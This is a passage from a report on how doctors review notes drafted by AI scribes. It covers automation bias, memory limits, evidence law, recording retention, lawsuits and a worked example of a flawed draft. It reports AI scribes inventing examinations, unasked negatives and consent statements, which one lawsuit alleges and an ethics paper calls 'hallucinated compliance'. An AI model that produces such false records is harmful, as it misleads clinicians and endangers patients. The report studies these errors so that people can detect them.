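The transcriptionists' edit reduced the number of significant errors by 427 (91%), and the physicians roughly halved the 41 that remained. These are net changes, since either reader could also have introduced errors. A clinic that uses an AI scribe usually has no transcriptionist, so it should expect a much smaller improvement from a doctor's review than the fall from 63.6% to 7.8%.

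The table is not a fair comparison of direct verification with memory. Transcriptionists normally edit with the recording playing, but they also went first and removed the errors that were easiest to find, and they were trained for the job and had time set aside for it. The table does show how many errors a good check against the audio can remove, and that physicians still missed half of the remaining errors in notes they had composed themselves.

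The physicians may have checked some facts more closely than others. Between the transcriptionist's version and the signed note, medication errors of any importance fell from 15 to 6, but errors in the physical examination stayed at 15. The counts are small, and a few difficult notes could account for the difference.

Both readers missed one medication error. A physician dictated oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, as "5 mg oral q4h PRN for pain", meaning every four hours as needed. The speech recogniser dropped "PRN", so the signed note listed the drug as every four hours for pain. The drug, dose and interval are correct and the sentence reads normally, but a patient who follows it could take far more oxycodone than the physician intended.

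These experiments tested message replies, hospital summaries, discharge notes drawn from records, and dictation, but not notes from an AI scribe. The Davis and Irvine studies used real scribe notes, but neither independently established which errors the notes contained. The experiments therefore can't provide a detection rate for scribe notes. They do make it hard to assume that a doctor who signs a note has found nearly all its serious errors, and the reasons reviewers miss errors apply at least as much to a scribe's draft.

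### Why a fluent draft lowers suspicion

A language model's mistakes rarely come with the misspellings and unfinished sentences of a hurriedly typed note. In *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review), William Small, who led the hospital summary study, warns that AI can convince clinicians, especially busy ones, that its output is correct.

The problem is worse when drafts are usually right. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes automation complacency as the tendency to monitor a system poorly, especially when it is highly reliable. If 5.3% of drafts contain a potentially serious error, as the Davis physicians judged, a doctor will read about 18 drafts without such an error for every draft that has one, and she will learn that checking rarely turns one up. AHRQ also notes that people rely more on automation when they are short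 of time or have a heavy workload, which is also when doctors most want a scribe.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether physicians who know about these risks can resist bad advice. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

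Physicians given only sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. This is an average over six cases, and in three of them both groups received sound advice. If the flawed advice had no effect on those three, it lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, so some physicians assigned flawed advice may never have seen the errors.

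The physicians were diagnosing invented patients, not checking a record of what somebody said. They also had more than 12 minutes per case, far longer than most doctors spend on a draft. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the trial had no untrained group. The trial shows that training didn't prevent the effect, but training may still have reduced it.

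Experience seems to reduce the problem but not eliminate it. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, a much higher error rate than radiologists would meet in practice.

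Another study in the review is more relevant to omissions. Ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases unaided. The study was small, and its cases were chosen to include many errors, but it suggests that people search less thoroughly when a machine flags nothing. A note that omits breathlessness, or an automated checker that raises no flag, could have a similar effect on a clinician reviewing the note.

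Fluent writing is a less certain cause. Sánchez calls it plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. In one experiment he cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. A doctor might trust a capable colleague's draft just as much, but a colleague who had been in the room could tell her which parts he was unsure of.

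### Why omissions test memory harder than false statements

Biro suggests that omissions are the hardest errors to find. This fits how memory generally works, since people recognise something in front of them more easily than they recall it unprompted. Multiple-choice questions are easier than fill-in-the-blank ones for the same reason.

Recognition can also mislead, because a false statement can feel familiar for the wrong reason. A doctor who has heard several patients deny chest pain that morning may remember the denial but not whether it came from this patient. An invented denial is especially hard to reject from memory, because she would have to be sure she never asked the question.

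Reading the draft can also change what the clinician remembers. In an experiment published in 1978, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed people slides of a car at a stop sign and later asked some of them a question that mentioned a yield sign. Many of those people then chose a slide with a yield sign as the one they had seen. Psychologists have argued ever since about whether the question altered the original memory or filled a gap in it.

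Reading the draft first can make a memory check less reliable. A doctor who reads "amlodipine 10 mg" before trying to recall the dose may then be sure she heard 10. Her memory would agree with the draft partly because it came from the draft. She could reduce this risk by writing down the dose, any allergies and the main decisions before opening the draft. This would take a few seconds per patient and give her an independent record to compare with the draft, although her notes could also be wrong.

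### Writing, delay and similar patients

People tend to remember information better when they produce it than when they only read it. Psychologists call this the generation effect. AHRQ suggests that clinicians who rely on AI scribes may recall patients' details less well than if they had written the notes. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro's concern about doctors knowing their cases less well, described earlier, rests on a similar idea.

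The physicians in the dictation study had composed their notes aloud, and those in Seoul had written their own version of each case before seeing the AI draft. Both groups had a memory advantage that doctors lose when software writes the first version, so doctors reviewing scribe drafts in a clinic may do worse than these results suggest.

However, clinicians in the studies that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed said that scribes let them give patients their undivided attention, and a doctor who watches the patient instead of a keyboard may form a better memory of the visit. AHRQ describes poorer recall only as a possibility, and the net effect could differ between doctors who used to type during the visit and those who wrote everything up in the evening.

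Delay is easier to measure. In the dictation study, half the notes waited more than 23 hours between the transcriptionist's edit and the physician's signature, and one waited 146 days. The Davis physicians were much quicker with the drafts they rated, but they had received regular reminders.

By the next day, a doctor may have seen 20 more patients, several of them taking the same few drugs for high blood pressure. She may remember that someone's amlodipine dose went down but not be sure whose. She is likely to remember unusual details and her own decisions longer than routine answers or numbers. She will probably still know that she sent a patient for an urgent scan, but she may not remember whether he said 5 mg or 10 mg, or whether she asked him about fever.

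The facts doctors forget fastest are among those that AI scribes handle badly. Reviewing drafts soon after the visit should help with all of them, but a doctor who never took in a number won't remember it however soon she reviews the draft, so she needs to check doses and allergies against a source.

### Matching the check to the error

Direct verification can also miss an error if the doctor checks the note against the wrong source. The clearest example is a consultation through an interpreter, where the mistake may occur before the scribe processes anything. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two products on simulated visits containing 20 interpreter errors. One product carried 11 of them into its notes and the other carried 12. Ten of the 20 errors involved the patient's words, and one product carried over eight of these while the other carried over all ten.

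In one visit, the patient said that she didn't hear well, and the interpreter left it out. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language never learns of the hearing problem, so checking the note from memory won't reveal the omission. The patient's original words are in the audio, but only someone who understands the language can find them.

The scribes did better with errors in the interpreter's version of the clinician's words. One carried over three of ten, and the other carried over two. The clinician should also have a better chance of catching these errors, because she knows what she said.

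The table compares the three kinds of review across the main classes of error. Its entries follow from how each error arises and are not measured detection rates.

| Error in the draft | Skimming | Memory check | Direct verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission of something the patient said | Misses it, unless a standard section is blank | Finds it only if the doctor recalls it unprompted | The full audio reveals it; the transcript does too, if the recogniser captured the words |
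| Omission of an unspoken finding, such as swollen ankles | Misses it | The best chance of finding it | Audio and transcript can't help; the doctor must examine the patient again |
| Fabricated examination in a telephone visit | Finds it if she notices the type of visit | Should find it easily | The appointment record shows that the visit was by telephone |
| Polarity error, such as "denies breathlessness" | Finds it only if another part of the note contradicts it | Unreliable, especially after a delay | The audio reveals it; the transcript does only if the language model made the error |
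| Unasked negative | Misses it, because it looks routine | Unreliable, because she must be sure she never asked | The audio or a complete transcript shows that nobody asked |
| Wrong drug or dose | Finds only implausible ones | May find a drug she chose herself; weak on numbers | The audio shows what people said; the package and pharmacy record help establish what the patient takes |
| Proposed drug recorded as prescribed | Usually misses it | Good soon after the visit | The list of orders settles it |
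| Relative's illness recorded as the patient's | Usually misses it | Good if the conversation was memorable | The audio reveals it; the transcript does if it labels the speakers correctly |
| Interpreter's error in the patient's words | Misses it | Misses it, because the doctor heard the same error | The audio reveals it to someone who speaks the patient's language |
| Accurate but irrelevant text | Finds it | Finds it if she remembers why the patient came | Misses it, because the text matches the source |

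## What a signed note must withstand in a deposition

A signature doesn't show how a doctor reviewed a note, and perhaps no one will ask her unless a patient sues. In an American lawsuit, the patient's lawyer can question the doctor in a deposition, under oath and before trial. It usually takes place in an office or by video, without a judge, while a court reporter records every word. If the doctor gives a different answer at trial, the lawyer can read the earlier one to the jury.

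Depositions often take place years after the visit. By then the doctor has seen thousands of other patients and may remember nothing about this one beyond what the note contains.

Suppose the signed note from the hypothetical blood pressure visit contains the false statement "Denies breathlessness". Three years later the patient has severe heart failure, and her lawyer argues that the doctor should have investigated sooner. The doctor's lawyer wants to rely on that statement, but the patient remembers the conversation differently, so the doctor must explain where it came from.

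This report calls a note "deposition-grade," which is not a legal category, if someone can trace each material statement in it to a source and the clinician who signed it can say how she checked that statement. A statement is material if it could change the patient's treatment or the outcome of the case. A note can meet this standard and still be wrong. For example, "Patient reports taking 5 mg" meets it if the clinician checked those words against the recording, even if the tablets at home are 10 mg. A note that gives the correct dose does not meet the standard if the clinician signed it without checking the dose.

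To prove malpractice, a patient generally has to show that her care fell below the accepted standard and that this harmed her. An error in the note isn't enough by itself. But the note is also evidence about the rest of the visit, so an error that harmed nobody can still weaken the doctor's defence.

### What the evidence rules require

The main legal obstacle to using a note at trial is the rule against hearsay. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. The University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)* reproduces the federal rules. Most malpractice suits are in state courts, but many states model their rules on the federal ones.

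The hearsay rule usually doesn't prevent a patient from using a note against the doctor who signed it. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a statement that a party made or adopted as true is not hearsay when the opponent offers it against that party. A doctor who signs a scribe's draft has probably adopted it. The exceptions below therefore matter most when the doctor offers the note in her own favour.

The usual hearsay exception for medical notes is Rule 803(6), on records of a regularly conducted activity. *§ 33.10 Business Records* lists its requirements. The record must describe an act, event, condition, opinion or diagnosis. Someone with knowledge must have made it, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time. The organisation must have kept it in the course of its regular activity, and making such records must be its regular practice. The person in charge of the records, or another qualified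 witness, must establish all this by testimony or certificate.

A scribe's note from an ordinary clinic easily meets most of these requirements, and software that drafts within minutes does well on timing. The knowledge requirement is harder to meet because the software has no knowledge of the patient. The rule does allow a record made from information passed on by someone with knowledge, as the doctor and patient do when they talk, but an examination that the software invented doesn't qualify because nobody passed it on. The patient's own words within the note need a separate justification. Rule 803(4) can provide one because it covers statements made for medical diagnosis or treatment, but only if the patient actually made them. If she said she was breathless, the rule doesn't cover a line in the note saying she denied it.

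Even if the note meets every requirement, the other side can try to keep it out by showing that the source of the information, or the method or circumstances of its preparation, indicates a lack of trustworthiness. The patient's lawyer might present the product's error rates, or evidence that the doctor signed a whole clinic's notes in ten minutes. The hospital could respond with its audits of signed notes and evidence of what the doctor checked. It isn't clear how much of the lawyer's evidence a judge would accept as a reason to exclude the note. The judge could also admit the note and let the jury decide how much to believe it.

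Rule 803(5), on recorded recollection, applies when a witness once knew something but can no longer recall it well enough to testify fully and accurately. She must have "made or adopted" the record while the matter was fresh in her memory, and the record must accurately reflect what she knew. The word "adopted" helps doctors who use AI scribes, since they didn't write the first draft. A doctor who read the draft closely and signed it the same evening has a good case that she met these requirements. One who signed it a week later will struggle to show that the visit was still fresh, and one who signed it unread can't honestly swear that it reflected what she knew. If the judge accepts the record, her lawyer may read it to the jury, but only the other side can offer it as an exhibit.

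Rule 612 deals with refreshing a witness's memory, as when a doctor reads the note, remembers the visit, and testifies from memory. An article from the American Bar Association explains that the evidence is then her testimony, not the note. It therefore doesn't matter who wrote the document or when, and an unsigned draft or a raw transcript could be used to refresh her memory. If her memory doesn't return, the hearsay rules determine whether the document itself can be admitted, according to official commentary published by the Hawaii State Legislature.

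If a doctor refreshes her memory in order to testify, the other side may get to see whatever she used. Rule 612, as printed in Crushendo's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, lets the opposing party inspect the document, question her about it and introduce the parts that relate to her testimony. *§ 21.06 Right of Inspection* explains that the other side has a right to see documents a witness uses on the stand, while the judge decides whether it can see those she read beforehand. *Writing Used to Refresh Memory* notes that federal courts have applied the rule to depositions too, though they may protect a lawyer's selection of documents if nobody has established that the witness relied on them. A doctor who plays the recording the night before her deposition may therefore have to hand it over.

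| Rule | Who must have made the statement | When | Difficulty for a scribe's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 803(6), regular records | Someone with knowledge, or an author working from what that person passed on | At or near the time | Nobody with knowledge supplied an invented statement |
| 803(5), recorded recollection | The witness, or someone else whose record she adopted | While the matter was fresh in her memory | She must have known what she was adopting |
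| 612, refreshed memory | Anyone | Any time | She must really remember, and may only think she does after reading the note |

State rules can be stricter than the federal rule on recorded recollections, 803(5). Texas excludes a recorded recollection if the circumstances of its preparation "cast doubt on its trustworthiness" (Texas Evidence, *Rule 803 Texas Rules of Evidence*), wording that the federal rule lacks. A Texas doctor could swear that a note reflected what she knew at the time and still have to defend how she and the software produced it.

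### Questions the doctor should expect

The patient's lawyer may ask the clinician whether she read a particular line before she signed the note. After three years, she can probably say truthfully only that she doesn't remember this note but reads all her notes. That answer can help her, because American courts accept a person's habit as evidence of what she did on a particular day. The lawyer will then want to see the audit trail, the record system's log of who opened, changed and signed a record, and when. If it shows that she signed 22 notes in nine minutes on the evening she signed this one, the jury is unlikely to believe that she reads them all.

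A lawyer may ask the doctor what she checked the note against. Memory can be a good answer, and for the swollen ankles it is the only one available. A doctor who signed an hour after the visit can defend that answer. If she signed the next afternoon, the lawyer will ask how many patients she had seen in between.

If the clinician says that she checked the chart, the audit trail may support her. According to *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*, an audit trail records which parts of the chart a user viewed as well as what she entered or changed. An entry showing that she opened the medication list two minutes before signing would be reasonable evidence that she compared the doses. Looking at a box of tablets leaves no entry in the audit trail, so she would need to have written down that she did it. The chart can't confirm "Denies breathlessness", so she would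 have to say that she replayed the recording or read the transcript, and the log of that may belong to the scribe's supplier.

A lawyer may ask a doctor how long she had the note open. A 500-word note takes about two minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so she couldn't have read it in eight seconds. But if her AI scribe drafts notes in a separate app, she may have spent five minutes editing there before pasting the text into the record and signing. The hospital's log would show only the last few seconds, and she would need the app supplier's log to prove the rest.

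Suppose a doctor signs an AI-drafted note of a telephone call that records a physical examination. If a lawyer asks about it in a deposition, her only good answer is that she didn't examine the patient, the software added the section, and she failed to remove it. The lawyer will then ask what else she missed. The examination may have nothing to do with the claim, but she now has to persuade a jury that she carefully considered "Denies breathlessness" when she overlooked an impossible examination in the same note. An invented examination is therefore more damaging in a deposition than its effect on the patient's care might suggest.

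The lawyer will probably ask about the hospital's rules too. Insurers advise practices to set a deadline for review. If the hospital's deadline is 48 hours and the doctor took five days, the lawyer can point out that she missed it. A strict policy that staff ignore may be worse for the hospital than a modest one they follow.

### What the surviving records would reveal

National Law Review's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* warns hospital lawyers that a single visit can produce audio, a transcript, summaries, a draft and system logs, and that each may have its own retention period. The table shows what four of these records could contribute to the dispute about breathlessness.

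| Record | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | The patient said that she got breathless on the stairs | Whether the doctor heard her, and whether she read the line in the draft |
| Transcript | The speech recogniser captured the remark, lost it or reversed it | What the patient said, if the recogniser got it wrong |
| Draft | The false denial was already there, or the doctor added it | Whether she noticed it |
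| Audit trail | When she opened and signed the note, what she changed, and which other parts of the chart she viewed | What she read or thought while it was open |

The draft can help either side. If it contained "Denies breathlessness" and the doctor changed four other lines, her edits show that she worked on the note but also that she left this line alone. If the draft correctly recorded the breathlessness and she replaced it with a denial, she can't blame the software. Some organisations keep drafts, since Guo and colleagues compared them with signed notes at Irvine. If the draft wasn't kept, nobody can reliably recreate it from the recording, because a scribe given the same visit twice will produce different notes, according to Healthcare Dive.

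### Keeping or deleting the recording

A recording could settle the dispute about breathlessness, which no log can do, so a careful doctor has good reason to want one. If the patient did deny the symptom, a few seconds of audio would support the doctor far better than an AI-drafted sentence. Patients also have reasons to want recordings kept. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* argues for preserving patients' own words because clinicians can ignore or play down what patients say, and warns that suppliers who delete these records risk erasing the patient's account. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* proposes using transcripts to audit care, which also requires keeping them.

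The first argument for deleting recordings is privacy. A stolen recording exposes far more than a stolen note, and it may include relatives who never agreed to take part or things nobody meant to record. Mondaq's *Ready, Set, Press Pause* warns that some tools keep recording when a caller is on mute or after some participants have hung up.

Doctors also have a legal worry, which the ethics paper acknowledges. A patient's lawyer who obtains a transcript can compare it with the note line by line and ask about every difference. Many differences will be harmless, because a good note leaves out most of a conversation, but the doctor will still have to explain them under oath.

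Whether patients and their lawyers can get these recordings is unsettled. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* notes that someone could request them for a complaint or a malpractice case, and that how they relate to the formal record is unclear. One court has ruled on part of the question. In *Raphael v. Mantei*, a patient in Washington State sought the scribe's recording of a telehealth visit with her primary care doctor. AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that in August 2026 a Clark County judge ruled against her, finding that the audio served an administrative purpose and so fell outside her right of access. The AMA, which filed a brief in the case, argues that courts should also shield such material from discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains evidence from the other.

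The ruling comes from a trial court, so it doesn't bind other judges. It also concerns a patient's right to see her records, not what a party in a malpractice suit can demand. It therefore doesn't guarantee that lawyers will never hear a doctor's recordings. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* describes the dispute as a possible sign of future litigation.

Deleting recordings also carries legal risk. American courts generally expect people to preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, and a judge can penalise those who destroy it after that. A hospital that deletes every recording after 30 days, and suspends deletion when a patient complains, can defend its schedule much more easily than a doctor can defend deleting one recording the day after a bad outcome.

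Deleting the audio also removes evidence that could have helped either side. A doctor who reviews her notes carefully may lose more than one who doesn't, because the recording would mostly have supported her. But few clinics are likely to keep audio long enough for a deposition, so three years later the doctor will usually have to rely on the note, the audit trail and whatever she wrote down about her checks.

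### Does it help to label the note as AI-generated?

Labeling a note as AI-drafted lets the next reader know how the text was produced, which may explain an odd phrase and prompt a second look at a surprising dose. Labeling is also honest with the patient.

If a note ends with "Generated by AI and may contain errors," the patient's lawyer can ask the doctor in a deposition whether she believed that when she signed, and what she did to find the errors. If she did nothing, the disclaimer shows that she knew about the risk. It could also make it harder for her to use the note in her own favour, since the other side could quote the hospital's own words to challenge the note's trustworthiness.

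The statement "I have reviewed this note and confirm its accuracy" avoids that problem, but if a template added it, the lawyer will ask whether it would have appeared even if the clinician hadn't read the note. If the log shows that she spent eight seconds on the note, she has signed a false statement about her own review, in addition to the false record that the patient denied breathlessness.

A line recording a particular check would be more useful. "Amlodipine 5 mg confirmed with pharmacy record; allergies confirmed with patient" identifies two facts and their sources, and the doctor can rely on it even if she has forgotten the visit. She can't use it to show that she checked anything else in the note, such as "Denies breathlessness". The line is useful only if she writes it after doing the checks, so a template shouldn't fill it in.

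Some states are starto regulate clinician review of AI-drafted text. PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules* reports that California requires a disclaimer on AI messages that no clinician has read, and that Rhode Island requires both notice to the patient and review of the note. California's disclaimer warns that review hasn't happened and doesn't substitute for it. In Rhode Island, a lawyer could ask whether the doctor met a legal duty as well as a professional one.

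### Correcting a note after signing

A doctor can change the draft freely until signing it. After that, other people may already have relied on the text, so a correction needs to leave the original readable. Doctors usually do this with a dated addendum, a separate entry that identifies its author and explains what was wrong. For the telephone visit it might read: "Addendum, March 12. This visit took place by telephone and I did not examine the patient. The examination section is an error in the AI draft that I did not remove before signing."

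The addendum is embarrassing, but it gives the doctor a good answer to the question about the telephone call because it shows that she found the error herself, when she found it, and what she did about it. It should also state the source of any new fact. "Patient called today and confirmed that she has been breathless on the stairs since January" is much stronger than just changing "denies" to "reports". The doctor also needs to tell anyone who received the wrong version.

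A silent correction replaces the old text without visibly marking the change, but the audit trail will usually preserve the time of the change and the user's name. *Electronic health records* notes that computerised records make such changes easy to detect.

*Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice* describes three lawsuits over altered charts, none involving an AI scribe. In one, *Buchanan v Metrolina Medical Associates*, a patient died of a blood clot in the lung the day after an emergency visit. Metadata proved that the physician had added to the chart after the death, including a note that the patient had declined an electrocardiogram. In another, *Perry v United States*, a physician altered the records of two earlier visits to hide a five-week-old baby's fever. The baby turned out to have meningitis, and the case ended in a $20 million verdict.

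The third case, *Lei*, is closest to the problem of a missing symptom. A 21-month-old child died after a late diagnosis of a trapped hernia. Before trial, someone deleted a note about the child's green, bile-stained vomit, and the deletion contributed to a $3.28 million verdict for the patient's side. The delay itself may have been reasonable, so the doctor might have had a defensible case if the record had been honest.

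An addendum written the next morning looks like ordinary care, but after a lawyer's letter arrives, even a truthful addendum looks like an attempt to improve the evidence. A doctor who finds an error after that letter should speak to her insurer or lawyer before adding anything, and should not change the original note.

### What the courts have and haven't decided

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a clinician adequately reviewed an AI scribe's note. Healthcare Dive reported in September 2026 that there were no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer quoted in the article, cautioned that this doesn't mean there are none, since malpractice suits take a long time to work through the courts. Lawyers therefore infer much of their current advice to doctors about scribe notes from general rules and older cases.

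The lawsuits that have become public mostly concern recording. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*, patient Jose Saucedo filed a proposed class action in San Diego in late November 2025 against Sharp HealthCare, a local health system. He alleges that one of its clinics used the AI scribe Abridge to record his July appointment without his consent.

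The complaint against Sharp HealthCare bears directly on review because it alleges that the software automatically added statements to charts that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even when this hadn't happened (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). Saucedo says he learned of the recording by reading his own notes. According to the suit, the clinic apologised, acknowledged the recording and told him that the file could stay on the supplier's servers for about a month. The suit estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients.

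No reported finding confirms these allegations, and Sharp said it couldn't comment on pending litigation. If the claim about the notes is true, every clinician who signed one vouched for a conversation that never took place. The ethics paper calls this kind of error "hallucinated compliance", meaning standard wording about something that nobody discussed or did. A clinician who reads that far should catch it from memory, because she knows whether she asked for consent. The recording that Saucedo objects to could also be the best evidence of whether anyone asked for his consent.

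Later suits raise similar issues about consent. TechTarget reports an April 2026 suit against two Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare. National Law Review's *AI in the Exam Room* describes a complaint against Allegheny Health Network alleging that patients knew about the AI tool but not that their conversations would go to its supplier. National Law Review's *The Doctor Is In … and So Is the AI* covers a mother's allegation, in a suit against Dayton Children's Hospital, that the supplier used recordings of her children's visits to improve its models. None of these accounts describes a dispute about how carefully a clinician read a note.

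The most relevant verdict is older and involves human transcriptionists. In March 2008 Sharron Juno, a 59-year-old woman with diabetes, left Thomas Hospital in Alabama after treatment for a blocked dialysis port. Rubin, Russell and Cohn report in *Legal Review & Commentary* that her doctor dictated a discharge summary, which the hospital's transcription company passed to two subcontractors in India. The doctor had prescribed 8 units of Levemir, a long-acting insulin, but the typed summary listed 80.

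The doctor hadn't reviewed or signed that summary. According to testimony, hospital staff couldn't access the original discharge and medication forms because the records department was scanning them. So a nurse copied the medication details from the unsigned summary onto an admission order that already had the doctor's signature, which made it look like a valid order. Staff at a rehabilitation facility gave Juno 80 units, her heart and breathing stopped, and she died eight days later without regaining consciousness.

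Juno's family sued the hospital, the transcription company and both subcontractors. They claimed that the companies had transcribed the summary negligently, that the defendants had failed to catch the error, and that the hospital had broken its own procedures by preparing orders from an unreviewed document. All the defendants denied liability, though one subcontractor reportedly settled just before the verdict. On December 13, 2012, more than four years after the death, the jury found all the defendants negligent and awarded $140 million. Business Alabama's *Top Dollar Jury Awards* reports that this was double what the family's lawyer had recommended. The hospital called the verdict excessive, according to AP (2012), and Rubin and colleagues noted that an appeal or a negotiation could still reduce it.

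The jury's finding of negligence doesn't establish that it accepted every claim the family made. The size of the award also partly reflects facts with no parallel in a clinic that uses an AI scribe, such as testimony that outsourcing saved the hospital two cents per line of text. The case can't show what a court would expect of a doctor who reads a draft and misses an error, because this doctor never saw the draft and wasn't a defendant. It does show that a draft can do harm before anyone reviews it. An AI scribe that sends doses to an order form or a referral letter before the doctor signs the note would create the same risk, and careful review at signing wouldn't remove it.

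## One draft note reviewed under each standard

The three views of adequate review are easier to compare on a single note. The consultation, draft and records below are invented. Six of the draft's eight errors closely resemble errors in the commercial notes that Fox and colleagues audited. The other two are a stopped drug listed as current and a missing family history.

A 54-year-old man comes to a clinic for a blood pressure review. He takes 50 mg of losartan a day. He used to take lisinopril, another blood pressure drug, but stopped in the spring because it made him cough. The doctor asks about allergies while he is taking off his coat, and the microphone picks up only the rustle of the coat. When she asks about chest pain, he answers, "No pain, a tightness on the stairs." Tightness on exertion can be angina, so she asks him to book an ECG (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity)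 at reception. She also suggests atorvastatin, which lowers cholesterol, but he would rather wait for his next blood test, and she agrees. At the door he mentions that his father had a heart attack at 48. Neither of them mentions fainting during the visit.

The draft reads: "Medications: losartan 15 mg daily, lisinopril 10 mg daily. No known allergies. Denies chest discomfort or fainting. ECG performed today. Started atorvastatin 20 mg." It doesn't mention his father.

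Some of these errors make the others worse. A colleague who opens this note next month will read about a man with no symptoms, no family history and a completed ECG, and will have little reason to suspect heart disease or to notice that nobody has done the ECG.

The clinic's other records are imperfect too. The chart has the right losartan dose, but it still lists lisinopril because nobody removed it, and its allergy field is empty. The pharmacy last dispensed lisinopril in March. The speech recogniser transcribed "fifty" as "fifteen" but captured everything else that was audible. The scribe's supplier keeps the audio and transcript for 30 days. Hawaii Pacific Health, a medical group, had the same arrangement. Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026) studied its scribe pilot in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*.

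### A full read from memory

The first doctor reads the whole draft at half past five, seven hours after the visit, and compares it with what she remembers. She should catch the errors about the ECG and the atorvastatin, because both were her decisions and she knows she hasn't seen a tracing. The ECG may also remind her of the tightness, which was why she wanted the test.

Both drug errors look odd to someone who knows the drugs. Losartan tablets don't normally come in 15 mg, and doctors rarely combine losartan with lisinopril. But the clinician can't work out the right dose just by noticing that 15 mg is odd. If she changes it to 50 mg because that is a common dose, she will be right about this patient, but the same guess would be wrong for a patient who takes 25 mg.

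The microphone missed the patient's answer about allergies, but the doctor may have heard it. If so, her memory is the only record of what he said, and by evening she has asked many other patients the same question. The denial of fainting is just as hard to judge from memory. She may not remember his father's heart attack at all, because nothing in the draft reminds her of it.

Doctors may be better at noticing omissions than this suggests. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians in Biro's experiment caught omissions about as often as objective errors, but the experiment used drafted replies to patients, not scribe notes.

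### Named facts checked against sources

The second doctor checks each item on a list against a source. The list covers the dose of each drug, whether the patient still takes it, allergies, new prescriptions, and tests. For the first two items, whether she finds the error depends on which source she uses.

The transcript gives the losartan dose as "fifteen", so checking the note against it would only confirm the mistake. The chart and the pharmacy record both show 50 mg, and the doctor may also be able to hear "fifty" in the audio. For lisinopril, the chart is misleading. The patient says in the transcript that he or she stopped taking it, and the pharmacy record shows no supply since March. A doctor who checked both drugs against only the chart, or only the transcript, would miss one of the errors.

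None of these records can show whether the patient has allergies. The audio has only the rustle, and the empty field in the chart shows only that nobody filled it in. She has to ask him, and until she does, the note should read "not established".

She can check the atorvastatin and the ECG in seconds. The list of orders contains no atorvastatin prescription, and the results contain no ECG tracing. She can also check the appointment list to see whether he has booked the ECG, which matters more to him than the wording of the note.

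Her list ends there, so she signs the note with three errors uncorrected: the denial of chest discomfort, the denial of fainting and the missing family history. If the list included denials, as one of the checklists described earlier does, she would check them against the transcript. For the chest discomfort, she would have to read the man's whole answer, not just the words "no pain". For the fainting, she could search for "faint", "black out" and "pass out". If the transcript is complete, finding none of these would be good evidence that nobody asked about fainting.

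A comparison with recordings revealed a similar error in Ontario. *Double Checking Doctor Notes*, a page by the law firm Gluckstein, quotes the provincial Auditor General's finding that scribes had written "no masses found" when nobody in the recordings had discussed masses.

The draft omits his father's heart attack, which is harder to catch with a list because there is no entry to check. The doctor would have to read the whole transcript, or have "family history" on her list as something every such note should contain.

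### A read supported by automated flags

The third doctor opens the draft after two programs have compared it with the transcript. One program checks whether the transcript supports each statement in the note. The other lists the facts in the transcript and checks whether the note includes each one.

The first program is well suited to flagging the allergy and fainting entries, because nothing in the transcript supports them. These entries are among the hardest to check from memory. The program could also flag the lisinopril and the denial of chest discomfort, which the transcript contradicts. The atorvastatin and the ECG are harder because the doctor did propose both, so the program has to detect that she postponed the atorvastatin and sent him to book the ECG.

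The program can't flag the losartan dose, because the draft matches the transcript. Access to the chart would let it flag the dose, but the chart also lists lisinopril, so the program might then fail to flag lisinopril as an error.

The second program is meant to find facts like the father's heart attack. The fact-listing pipeline that Fox and colleagues tested missed most omissions, but its judgements look better than a plain checker's. On ten notes where the pipeline and the best plain checker gave different results, a physician on the team agreed with the pipeline's result every time. If the program flags the father's heart attack, the doctor should take the flag seriously.

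A flag also doesn't supply the missing fact, so when the third doctor sees "No support for allergy status," she still has to ask the patient about allergies.

### Which source settles each fact

The table gives general advice based on the example. In the last column, "data" means researchers or evaluators have used that kind of source to expose or prevent such errors. "Guidance" means established practice or expert advice recommends the check, and "reasoning" means the advice follows only from how the records are made. No study has tested the table as a whole, and the columns on memory and wording are based entirely on reasoning.

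| Fact | Source that settles it | When memory is enough | What to write if nothing settles it | Support for the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose of a current drug (losartan) | The package or pharmacy record for the strength, and the patient for how much he takes | Never, for the number | "Losartan, dose not established" | Data: Menz and colleagues' scribe recorded far more strengths correctly when it could see the packages |
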